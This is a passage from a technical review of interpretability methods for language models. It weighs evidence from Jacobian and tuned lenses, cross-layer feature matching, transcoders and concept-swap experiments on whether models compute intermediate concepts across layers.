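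Position pairs also contribute very unevenly to the average. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of them accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size. When they averaged over only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest Jacobians, the lens got better at finding intermediate results.

A more basic problem is that slopes describe vectors the model may never produce. In the invented example, the slope at 10 describes what would happen at 10.1, a strength that never occurs. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, proved that, under mild technical conditions, someone could change the lens's readout at will without changing the model's outputs on real text. When they restricted the lens to the directions in which real activations vary, it worked much worse. The lens's readout therefore depends partly on how the network responds to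 activations that never occur, though there is no obvious reason why an ordinary model's concepts would be hidden from a lens.

### Which layers and concepts the lens can read

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives useful readouts between about layers 38 and 92. Earlier readouts are noisy, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this could be either because the lens fails there or because the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words.

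They also looked for the boundary without using a lens. In 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the starting vector of the country's name with mixtures of two countries' vectors in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of countries. In the early layers, the vector at that position moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From around layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one of the two and switched abruptly between them. So something in the model does change at about that depth. But the experiment doesn't show that the earlier layers are empty, and a modified lens suggests that they aren't.

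Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, suspected that errors build up as the slopes are calculated backward from the last layer. Their R-lens treats some of the nonlinear steps as constant during that calculation. This leaves the model's activations unchanged, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens showed it only at layer 14. At the name "Michael Jordan", "basketball" appeared at layer 4 instead of layer 20.

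A report based on the Jacobian lens would have said that "Japan" emerges at layer 14, which is 12 layers too late. However, finding "Japan" at layer 2 doesn't show that the model has looked up where sushi comes from, because the starting vector for "sushi" probably already contains some information related to Japan, just as Pythia's starting vectors contain information about the location of places. Blank and colleagues also removed the lenses' directions for the unstated intermediate word on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all of their models, removing the R-lens's directions lowered accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's, which is some evidence that the R-lens isn't just finding associations that the model doesn't use. In the smallest models, the R-lens was no better than the Jacobian lens at finding the words.

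All of these lenses rank single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write can appear only through related words. For example, a lens can't show the phrase "the country that makes champagne", only single tokens such as "France". A concept may therefore seem to be missing at a layer only because the vocabulary has no token for it.

### How the lenses compare at finding unspoken words

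To test the lenses more widely, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts. Each prompt should require the model to use a known intermediate word that neither appears in the prompt nor comes next in the output. The sets covered two-step questions, arithmetic, misspelled words, questions in other languages, rhymes, and short passages that evoke something without naming it. They counted a word as found if it ranked among a lens's top $k$ words at any layer, and combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score.

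The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for the two-step questions and the evocative passages, but large for the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in the rhymes and the evocative passages. In those two sets, the researchers read the vector at a line break or a full stop, where the next token gives little information about the content.

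This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens finds more of these words, but the score doesn't count false alarms. A lens that showed the right word at one layer and irrelevant words at twenty others would get a perfect score. The test also assumes that the model computes the word the researchers expect.

The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the directions that best predicted the output weren't the ones that best revealed or influenced the intermediate steps. When they swapped concepts along each lens's directions, the Jacobian lens's swaps changed the answer most often.

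Results in other models are more mixed. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) examined language models that receive images through an adapter, and tested whether the lenses were biased toward certain words. In one model, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on patches showing a cat until about layer 45, even in pictures without dogs. Before that layer, a "dog" reading on a picture of a dog would therefore have been very weak evidence that the model had recognized the dog. The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer. In three Qwen models, however, it did so only weakly, and the logit lens did better in the late layers. The test used only six pictures of each animal.

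### The GPT-2 replication

An independent test compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did not beat the logit lens at any of the 11 layers tested in the small model, and beat it at only one of 23 in the medium model, by a single rank.

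On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens also predicted the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network, so the small models agree with the original paper on this measure. The replication also measured how well a vector's readout predicted the tokens one to five places further on, which is closer to what the lens is for, and the Jacobian lens did worse there too. Neither measure tests for an unspoken intermediate result, which is where the paper claims an advantage.

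The replication fitted its lens on 30 texts and later on 150, while the original used 1,000. The smaller sample probably didn't cause the failure, because on Sonnet 4.5 a lens fitted on only ten texts beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate words. The choice of models is a more likely cause. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and such small, old models may do little hidden reasoning for a better lens to find. According to *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, the lens does beat the logit lens at finding intermediate words in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, though both find almost none on the hardest prompts.

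The replication's most useful result is that much of the logit lens's apparent success in the early layers came from a bias toward common words. Both lenses end with the model's final normalization, which in GPT-2 adds the same fixed vector to every input. The scores this vector gives to words had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of word frequency. Subtracting the vector worsened the right token's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The logit lens still did better than the Jacobian lens at every layer.

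In a second check, the replication kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in the Jacobian lens's matrices, and the lens then came out ahead at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it gave only nine different top tokens, which were fillers such as commas and spaces. A readout can therefore score well by giving common tokens almost regardless of the prompt.

A researcher who reviewed the original paper at Anthropic's request was more favourable. With two junior researchers, the reviewer fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, a much larger open model, using 25 texts, and reproduced several of the paper's experiments. The reviewer still describes the lens as an approximation that will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer also notes that variants restricted to the current position scored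 only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the gain comes from including later positions.

The work on Qwen also illustrates the single-token limit. Qwen's vocabulary has Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean", and the lens showed them after ambiguous lines of text. A model without such tokens might represent the same thing, but the lens could not show it.

The two replications used very different models and asked different questions, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that researchers should recheck a lens on each new model, including how often it shows the same few words for unrelated prompts.

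### The case of "Guess-then-Refine"

Gupta and colleagues propose that models start with common words and then replace them with better ones, a process they call "Guess-then-Refine". The proposal depends heavily on one lens, the tuned lens. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, this lens mostly showed very common words, and the final output replaced about 80 percent of them. They explain that the early layers have not yet gathered much context or looked up stored facts, so a common word is the model's best guess.

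The logit lens shows the opposite on the same models. Its top tokens in the early layers are mostly outside the 1,000 most common. Gupta and colleagues reasonably discount this result because the logit lens is known to fail in early layers. But the evidence for early guesses then comes from a lens trained to imitate the model's output.

A lens of this kind will return common words whenever the vector tells it little. Suppose a layer contained no usable information at all. The tuned lens would then have to give the same probabilities $q$ for every prompt, and the choice that minimizes its training error is the average of the model's outputs:

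$$q(v) = \mathbb{E}[p(v)]$$

Suppose that on each of ten prompts, the model's final output gives 30 percent to "the" and 70 percent to a word that fits only that prompt. On average, "the" gets 30 percent and each of the other words gets 7 percent. The uninformed lens therefore shows "the" for all ten prompts, and the final output replaces it every time. This would look like guessing followed by refinement in all ten cases, even though the model never guessed "the".

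Something close to this happens in Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix leaves the vector almost unchanged. The tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens there comes from adding a vector that is the same for every input.

That is a different model from the four that Gupta and colleagues studied, and in Pythia the early readouts must contain some information about the final output. About 20 percent of the common words that the lens shows at the first layer match the final output. The ten most common tokens make up only a third of final outputs, so a lens that always showed the same one of them would probably match less often. The current word alone could explain the higher match rate, since some words are very often followed by "the" or "of".

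Gupta and colleagues anticipated the objection and offer three replies:

- The tuned lens doesn't give common tokens too much probability. Averaged over many prompts, its probabilities closely match those of the final layer.
- If the training method were responsible, common words should dominate at every layer, because each layer's lens has the same training objective. They dominate only in the early ones.
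- Common words still dominate when training gives them less weight. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training error cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top word in the early layers.

The first reply doesn't help because, as the example shows, a completely uninformed lens would pass this check perfectly. The second doesn't help either because, if the objection is right, common words will dominate only where the vectors contain little information.

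The third is stronger. An uninformed lens that could set each word's probability freely should have stopped showing "the", but the lens adds a vector to the stream and can't adjust every word separately. The researchers changed the weight of only one word, so whatever the lens adds to raise the other common words may raise "the" as well.

The paper's best evidence for two phases is the patching experiment described earlier, in which a vector from a sentiment task made the model answer a multiple-choice question with "positive" or "negative". That experiment doesn't need a lens. In three of the four models, the change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed exactly the permitted answers at the top, so the lens does seem to reflect something real in the middle layers. The lens didn't show the change in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top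 on the sentiment task. The experiment only covers questions with fixed options, so it doesn't test whether "the" was ever a guess on ordinary text.

The other objection is that Gupta and colleagues count every replaced word as refined. In Pythia, almost all of the rarer words that ranked first at the first layer no longer did at the last. If those words were rough drafts, we would expect the final words to resemble them, for instance in topic or part of speech. The replacement rate doesn't measure that resemblance.

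### What would settle the matter

The simplest test would be to compare the early readout for one prompt with the final output for another. If they matched about 20 percent of the time, as they do when both come from the same prompt, the early readouts would contain nothing specific to the prompt, and there would be no guess to refine. If they matched much less often, the early layers would contain at least some information about what comes next.

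A second test would be to train a tuned lens that ignores the stream and can only add a fixed vector. Any common word that both this lens and the full lens show comes from the lens. Researchers would then credit the model only with what the full lens shows beyond this at each layer. Repeating the reweighting experiment with all the most common words, instead of just "the", would show whether its result had depended on the other common words.

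To test for refinement, researchers could measure how closely each replaced word is related to the final word and compare this with the similarity of randomly paired words. Similarity should grow from layer to layer on individual prompts if the model is refining a concept. If early words are no closer to the final word than random words are until similarity suddenly jumps, "replacement" would be the better term.

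When a lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red", the order matters more than the exact layers. If the Jacobian lens, the R-lens and the logit lens all gave the same order on many prompts, that would be fairly convincing, because they have different biases. If "Mars" came before "red" under one lens and after it under another, the order would depend on the choice of lens and wouldn't be evidence about the model. Even if all three agreed, they use the same unembedding and could share its errors, so at least one measurement should avoid it, as the experiment with mixed countries did.

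## Whether a concept at one layer is the same concept at the next

Even if "Mars" appeared before "red" under every lens, the order wouldn't show that "red" developed from "Mars". To show that, researchers need a rule for when a feature at layer 8 and another at layer 22 count as the same concept at two stages. They use several rules, which can give different answers for the same pair of features.

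### Four rules that can disagree

| Rule | How researchers apply it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Similar direction | Calculate the cosine between the two features' vectors | Related but separate concepts can have similar vectors |
| Same inputs | Check whether both features are active on the same tokens | "France" and "Paris" often occur together without being one concept |
| Similar label | Have a language model describe each feature and compare the descriptions | Labels can be vague or wrong |
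| Causal dependence | Remove the earlier feature and see whether the later one weakens | A feature can depend on concepts that it isn't a version of |

Only causal dependence is direct evidence that a later concept descends from an earlier one. Refinement also requires the later concept to be narrower, as when a feature for European countries leads to one for France. By contrast, "France" depends on "champagne" but isn't a more exact version of it.

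The other rules take less work to apply. Comparing directions requires only the autoencoders' weights. For labels, *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) has a language model describe two features separately and judge whether they are similar. As a stricter check, it also substitutes one feature for the other and measures how much worse the predictions of the model being studied get.

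Similar directions can suggest that features in different layers represent one concept even when their labels suggest two. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) traced a London feature backward through Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, by repeatedly picking the feature with the most similar direction in the layer before. At layer 12 the feature is labeled "mentions of London and its associated contexts", but the features matched to it in earlier layers are about fashion.

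Other researchers had already noticed that strongly amplifying the London feature made the model write about fashion, design and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues conclude that the feature still contains the meaning of its ancestors. But the London and fashion vectors may be similar only because the two topics often come up together, and the model may compute neither from the other. Removing the fashion feature while the model reads about the London Underground would test this. If the London feature stays just as strong, or if the fashion feature wasn't active to begin with, "London" didn't develop out of "fashion" in that text.

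Features with almost identical directions can still behave differently. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained sparse autoencoders on a toy model whose true features were known. One true feature had a match with a cosine of 0.9997, but the match was never active on any of 500 inputs containing that feature. The toy model had stored two features along one line, pointing in opposite directions. The autoencoder had only one feature for that line, which could respond to only one of the two, and Bal's matching ignored the cosine's sign. Laptev and colleagues keep the sign, which avoids this error. But a feature's vector describes what the feature writes, and a different set of weights determines when it is active.

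### Persistence without refinement

The residual stream would produce long chains of matching features even if most layers did nothing to them. Suppose layer 5 adds $3v$ to the stream, where $v$ is the direction for "France". Unless a later layer cancels it, $3v$ is still in the stream at layer 30. Autoencoders trained at layers 6, 7 and 8 will all tend to find $v$, and the directions they find at neighbouring layers will have a cosine similarity close to 1. Laptev and colleagues cite earlier work that found most features in the stream change little from one layer to the next.

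A feature that persists in this way is the same concept at each layer by any reasonable rule, but it has not been refined. A feature is refined only if it changes in a particular way, such as by responding to fewer and more specific texts.

When features do change, similarity between neighbours can hide how far they have moved. Researchers often count two features as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two such turns in the same direction add up to 91 degrees, and the cosine between the first and the last vector is then

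$$2 \times 0.7^2 - 1 = -0.02$$

The feature at layer 10 would match one at layer 11, which would match one at layer 12, although the features at layers 10 and 12 are unrelated.

### Matching neighbouring layers and chaining the matches

Laptev and colleagues used a published set of autoencoders called Gemma Scope, with about 16,000 features at each location, and added their own for the output of attention. Their method has four steps:

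1. Take a feature from the stream after some layer.
2. Compare its direction with every feature in three other autoencoders, which describe the stream before that layer, the output of attention and the output of the feed-forward network.
3. Keep the best match in each. If only the match in the earlier stream is close, the layer probably passed the feature on. If only a match in attention or the feed-forward network is close, the layer probably created it. If both kinds are close, the layer probably modified an existing feature.
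4. Repeat from the match in the earlier stream, back to the first layer.

The result is called a flow graph. One such graph starts from a layer-24 feature for particle physics and the Standard Model. Its early-layer features are about experiments and physics in general, measurement becomes more prominent from layer 7, and the later ones are about particle theory. This looks like a broad idea becoming more specific.

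The links are weak where the meaning changes. At layer 7, the closest feature in the earlier stream is about dark matter and has a cosine of only 0.3, while a feed-forward feature about datasets and measurements has a cosine of 0.82. At layer 17, the closest earlier feature has a cosine of 0.48. For one of their steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues cut graphs wherever this cosine fell below 0.5. That cutoff would have broken the physics chain at both layers. A cosine of 0.3 is well above chance, since the best of 16,000 random directions in a space of this size would reach only about 0.08, but it is weak evidence that layer 7 refined an existing concept rather than adding a new one.

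Laptev and colleagues also checked whether each feature active in real text had active matches among the features closest to it in direction. The largest group had none. They label these features "From nowhere" and attribute them to sporadic activation or matching errors. In these cases, the rule based on directions and the rule based on inputs give different results.

Their most direct evidence of descent comes from deactivating features at layers 6, 12 and 18. They subtracted a feature's active match from the vector at one token and checked whether the feature switched off at the end of the layer. Removing the best match worked much more often than removing one chosen at random from the top five. When several matches were active, they usually had to remove all of them to switch the feature off. Even with no active match left, the feature was in many cases about as likely to stay on as to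 switch off, so it must have had causes that the graph missed.

The successes also come partly from the fact that each layer adds its output to the stream. Suppose a feature has strength 10 and its match in the earlier stream has a cosine of 0.95 with the direction that the feature responds to. Subtracting the match lowers the reading after the layer by 9.5 even if the layer does nothing. The test therefore confirms that the stream carried a direction forward, which refinement and persistence both predict. It would be more informative where the match has a low cosine, because the layer would then have to turn one feature into the other.

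In the steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues tried to stop the model from writing about science after a prompt on the problems of theoretical physics. They suppressed the topic more successfully with features from many layers of the flow graphs than with the ten features they had started from. Promoting a topic across many layers usually strengthened it but could make the text less coherent. These results are a good reason to use flow graphs for steering, but weak evidence that the features descend from one another. Suppressing twenty physics features should work better than suppressing ten even if none descends from another. The researchers had also checked the labels and kept features whose meaning stayed relevant to the theme.

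A flow graph is only as good as its weakest match. If each match is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that a chain of 20 matches is right throughout is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If errors were independent, each match would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time for a chain through 20 layers to be right 90 percent of the time. Errors probably aren't independent, since some features are harder to match than others. In the extreme case, if a tenth of features always led to wrong matches and the rest never did, 90 percent of chains would be right. But nobody has a list of correct matches to measure the error rate against, so a chain is at best a hypothesis about how a feature developed across layers.

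### Whether another autoencoder would find the same features

The arithmetic assumes that a right match exists. An autoencoder starts from random weights, and a different random seed can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if its input and output weights both matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. On a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, 30 percent were shared. On Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features, 42 percent were shared. Many of the unshared features had good labels, so a good label doesn't show that another seed would produce the same feature.

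This is a particular problem for flow graphs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They think this probably contributed to the success of an earlier study that matched features between the layers of Gemma 2. Laptev and colleagues built their flow graphs from the same autoencoders. If feature 500 starts with the same direction at layers 12 and 13, the two may still be close after training for that reason alone. Laptev and colleagues also tested Llama autoencoders and found roughly similar patterns of carried-over and new features, but they built no flow graphs for Llama.

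Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared almost every time and a tenth almost never. Their matching rule was looser, since it compared only output directions, and they used smaller autoencoders, which Paulo and Belrose had found overlap more.

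Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features, the ones that reappeared, harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This held even when they removed four times as many unstable features, to allow for how rarely those are active. Stable features often corresponded to phrases or broader meanings, and unstable ones to punctuation or fragments of words.

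The unstable features didn't reappear individually, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the space in every run, so they weren't just noise. One autoencoder might describe a plane with arrows pointing north and east, and another might describe the same plane with arrows pointing northeast and northwest. No arrow in one would then have a counterpart in the other at a threshold of, say, 0.8. The question of which arrow at layer 7 became which arrow at layer 8 then has no good answer, although one can still ask what happened to the plane.

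This suggests that claims about a feature's lineage across layers should use only features that reappear under a different seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most matches with the next layer involve those features anyway. In a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, but many still got high-scoring labels, as in the experiments by Heap and colleagues. Stability across seeds is therefore a useful check that labels don't provide.

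Features with matching directions can still have different effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends testing whether removing each matched feature changes the output in the same way. On DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. If language models behave similarly, matches are less reliable in early layers, which is where any account of refinement starts.

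### Training one set of features for several layers

Researchers can make features correspond across layers during training instead of matching them afterwards. The simplest way is to train one autoencoder for all layers, so that feature 500 has the same definition at every layer. This makes a feature's strength easy to follow from layer to layer, but a concept can be followed only if its direction stays the same. If the direction for "France" changes between layers 10 and 20, one feature will seem to fade and another to appear. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, object that such a strict constraint may miss abstractions that exist only at certain layers.

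Kaneko and colleagues propose a softer constraint, in which each layer keeps its own features but training rewards features that predict those of the next layer. Training starts at the last layer, whose features have to reproduce the model's output, and works backward. On eight models, features in neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than with other methods. Kaneko and colleagues point out that this is partly what they trained for, and they rely mainly on interventions as evidence. The training may also be why a chain of these features is easy to follow.

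A crosscoder allows the direction to change. It reads the vectors from several layers together, produces one list of feature strengths $z_i$, and reconstructs each layer's vector from the same list:

$$\hat{h}_\ell = \sum_i z_i\, d_{i,\ell}$$

where $d_{i,\ell}$ is the direction of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$. A single feature can therefore represent "France" at layers 10 and 20 even if the two directions are at right angles.

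However, since $z_i$ is the same for all layers, each feature has a fixed profile over depth. If the crosscoder learns that "France" is twice as strong at layer 20 as at layer 10, the same ratio applies to every text in which the feature is active. The crosscoder can't represent "France" emerging early in an easy question and late in a hard one unless it uses a separate feature for each. An apparently gradual rise may be an average that the crosscoder applies to every prompt.

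Crosscoder features are also less shared across layers than they look. *fmxcoders* reports that they write to all layers about equally, but that on average only one or two layers determine whether a feature is active. The features that depended on so few layers mostly detected surface patterns such as digits, while those that drew on many layers tended to represent concepts such as US states and cities. So a feature that writes to 20 layers isn't evidence that a concept spans them unless one also checks which layers activate it.

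### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

An autoencoder describes what is in the stream at one place but not how the model produced it. A transcoder instead imitates a feed-forward network, predicting the network's output from its input with a small number of active features (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024).

In a cross-layer transcoder, which Anthropic used for its circuit-tracing method in 2025, each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

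$$\hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{s \le \ell} D_{s\to\ell}\, z_s$$

Here $z_s$ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer $s$, and $D_{s\to\ell}$ contains what they write at layer $\ell$. If several layers strengthen the same concept, one feature can represent all their contributions.

To build an attribution graph for a prompt, researchers replace the feed-forward networks with the transcoder and keep the attention patterns from the original run fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's strength multiplied by the overlap between what it writes and what the second reads. They draw the strongest effects as arrows, from the words of the prompt to the answer. Unlike a flow graph, an attribution graph doesn't need two features to look alike, so it could connect "champagne" to "France" and "France" to "Paris" because each contributes to the next.

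But the arrows describe the replacement, which may reach the same outputs in another way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a toy two-layer network with four inputs, each either +1 or −1. The network computes whether the first two inputs differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results. Removing the second-layer neuron destroys the answer. Yet the cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs for all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly.

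The training objective encourages such shortcuts. It penalizes a cross-layer transcoder for active features, but having an active feature write to additional layers adds less penalty than activating new features would. In one common form, the penalty at a given strength is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$ for one feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, and 4 in total for four separate features that each write such a vector to one layer.

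Some preliminary evidence points to the same problem in language models. In the MIT software licence, the word "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Transcoders trained for individual layers of Gemma 2 2B suggested that the model combines a general preference for present-tense verbs with some memory of the licence. The cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model had simply memorized the text. Nobody knows which account is right, so this doesn't show that the cross-layer version is wrong. Per-layer transcoders aren't guaranteed to be faithful either. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a one-layer model that computes absolute values to show that a transcoder can diverge from a model's mechanism.

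For the champagne question, this failure would produce an arrow straight from "champagne" to "Paris", even if the model had computed "France" as an intermediate step. An attribution graph without an intermediate concept is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped it. Chaining matches can cause the opposite error, giving a concept a false ancestor.

### The Concept Allocation Zone

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tried to measure how concepts form without using autoencoders. He argues that a concept forms over a range of layers, which he calls its zone, rather than at a single layer. He tested seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, on 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, Claude wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts, and Henry recorded the vector at the last token of each text. At every layer, he calculated the separation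 between the two groups:

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B)}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the groups' average vectors, and the denominator measures the scatter within the groups. Henry looked for peaks in this curve and set the zone borders at the low points between them. He found an average of 2.2 zones per concept in each model.

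These zones always cover the whole network, because Henry sets no minimum score for a zone. In GPT-2 XL, the only zone for causation spans all 48 layers. Every concept is guaranteed to have a zone, so the existence of zones is not evidence that concepts form gradually.

The separation curve contains evidence, but separation can rise without refinement. Suppose an early layer moves the averages apart by 1 in one direction, and a later layer moves them apart by 1 at right angles to that. The distance between them grows to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so separation rises by 41 percent if the scatter stays the same, even if the later layer did not use the earlier layer's output.

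Henry's comparison suggests that something like this may happen. When a concept had two peaks, the average cosine between the directions that separated the groups at each peak was only 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02, so the two directions are related but mostly different, even though they come from the same texts with the same concept label. Henry leaves open whether one direction rotates gradually or the model has two separate representations.

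To test causation, he removed the separating direction at one layer and measured how much separation remained at the end of the network. In a companion study of 28 models, removing it at the peak of a weak zone reduced the separation by at least 20 percentage points in 98 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for layers far from any peak. The ratio between these two rates depends on the threshold, and ranges from less than 2 at 5 points to about 20 at 50 points.

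Henry acknowledges that the test is partly circular. Removing the difference between the averages eliminates the separation at that layer by definition, so only the effect on later layers is informative. The test also compares layers chosen for high separation with layers chosen for low separation. In a test of the model's behaviour, which avoids this problem, removing the direction at a peak suppressed the relevant next-token predictions no more than removing it at a matched control layer.

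The paper's second version confirms none of its seven predictions. The first version had reported that concepts peak in a similar order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47 and a positive value in all 26 models. When this was recalculated on 29 models, the median was 0.05 and only 17 values were positive. The companion study finds a moderate tendency (0.40) with 17 concepts, so there may be some common order. But the work adds little evidence that early stages of a concept develop into later ones, because it measures how well a model separates two groups of texts at each depth without testing whether the separation at one peak depends on the separation at an earlier one.

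### What would settle a lineage claim

A claim that "European country" at layer 12 becomes "France" at layer 22 should pass two tests. First, both features should reappear in autoencoders trained with other seeds, preferably with different seeds at the two layers. Second, removing "European country" should weaken "France" more than removing other layer-12 features that are equally strong and whose directions are equally similar to that of "France".

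Some of the drop may come from the running sum alone. If the removed feature has strength $a$ and direction $u$, and the later feature reads direction $e$, then

$$\text{drop caused by the layers in between} = \text{total drop} - a\,(u \cdot e)$$

If the total drop is 6 and $a\,(u \cdot e)$ is 5, the layers in between account for only 1. If $u$ and $e$ are at right angles, $a\,(u \cdot e)$ is 0 and those layers account for all 6. The researcher can check the value of $a\,(u \cdot e)$ by repeating the removal while holding the outputs of layers 13 to 22 at their original values.

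If removing an earlier feature weakens a later one, the later one depends on it but isn't necessarily a refined version of it. The most informative test would be to swap the earlier feature for a different one. If "European country" at layer 12 is an early version of the answer, replacing it with "Asian country" should make layer 22 change from "France" to a country in Asia. If "France" stays as strong as before, the model probably got it from the word "champagne" by another route, unless later layers compensated for the swap. For longer chains, researchers should run the same test between the first and last features as well as between neighbours.

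## Whether later layers use the concepts that are read out

Even without knowing where a concept came from, researchers can test whether later layers use it. Swapping "France" for "Italy" in the champagne example would be such a test. Gurnee and colleagues ran many swaps of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that a language model computes intermediate results in order and then uses them. But their paper also describes concepts that show up clearly under a lens and make no difference to some of the model's tasks.

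### Swapping a spider for an ant

One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To continue it, Sonnet 4.5 has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To find out whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant":

1. Take the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant" at some layer, $v_s$ and $v_a$.
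2. Find the amounts $c_s$ and $c_a$ for which $c_s v_s + c_a v_a$ comes closest to the residual stream $h$.
3. Exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the vector alone:

$$h' = h + (c_a - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_a)\,v_a$$

4. Do this at every token position over a band of layers, and let the model finish.

As an invented example, let $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_a = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (5.6, 0.8, 7)$. The stream then contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". Exchanging the two amounts gives $h' = (4, 4, 7)$. The last number, which stands for everything else in the vector, doesn't change. We have to solve for both amounts together because the two directions overlap. The dot product of $h$ with $v_a$ is 4, but $h$ contains only 1 unit of "ant".

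After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the correct number of legs for an ant, whereas damaging the vector could have produced any wrong answer. This case is not very convincing on its own, because 6 is a likely wrong answer to any question about legs.

A rhyming couplet provides stronger evidence that the model uses these concepts. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line, which it then ended with "the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model had apparently been using the planned ending to choose the words leading up to it.

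### Fifty two-step questions

Gurnee and colleagues used 50 two-hop prompts, which each require two facts, to measure how often swaps work. They replaced the unspoken concept with a random one from the same category and counted a swap as successful only if the model's top choice became the answer that fits the new concept. Swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval around 70 percent runs from about 56 to 81 percent, so Haiku's lower score could be due to chance.

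Such a swap could succeed even if no later layer looks up how many legs an ant has. The lens's direction for "spider" may contain a little of the direction for "8", and its direction for "ant" a little of the direction for "6". Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then also swap a little "8" for a little "6".

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Sonnet 4.5 by also swapping the answers directly and comparing the depths at which the two kinds of swap work. If the spider swap worked only because of the "8" inside it, both should start working at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. This is expected if the model finds the animal first and the number later, because swapping "8" for "6" does nothing in layers where the model has "spider" but not yet "8".

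I find this control persuasive, but it relies on the lens's directions for answers being as accurate as those for intermediate concepts at every layer. If the directions for answers were less accurate in earlier layers, the answer swap would start working only in later layers for that reason alone.

Another control built the concept's direction without the lens. For each of 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors over other prompts that hint at the same concept with different clues, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the resulting direction into a part that a combination of up to 25 lens directions can reproduce and a remainder. The lens part held only 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they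 held the lens part at its original value. (Holding it there also keeps the original concept in the stream, which by itself favours the original answer.)

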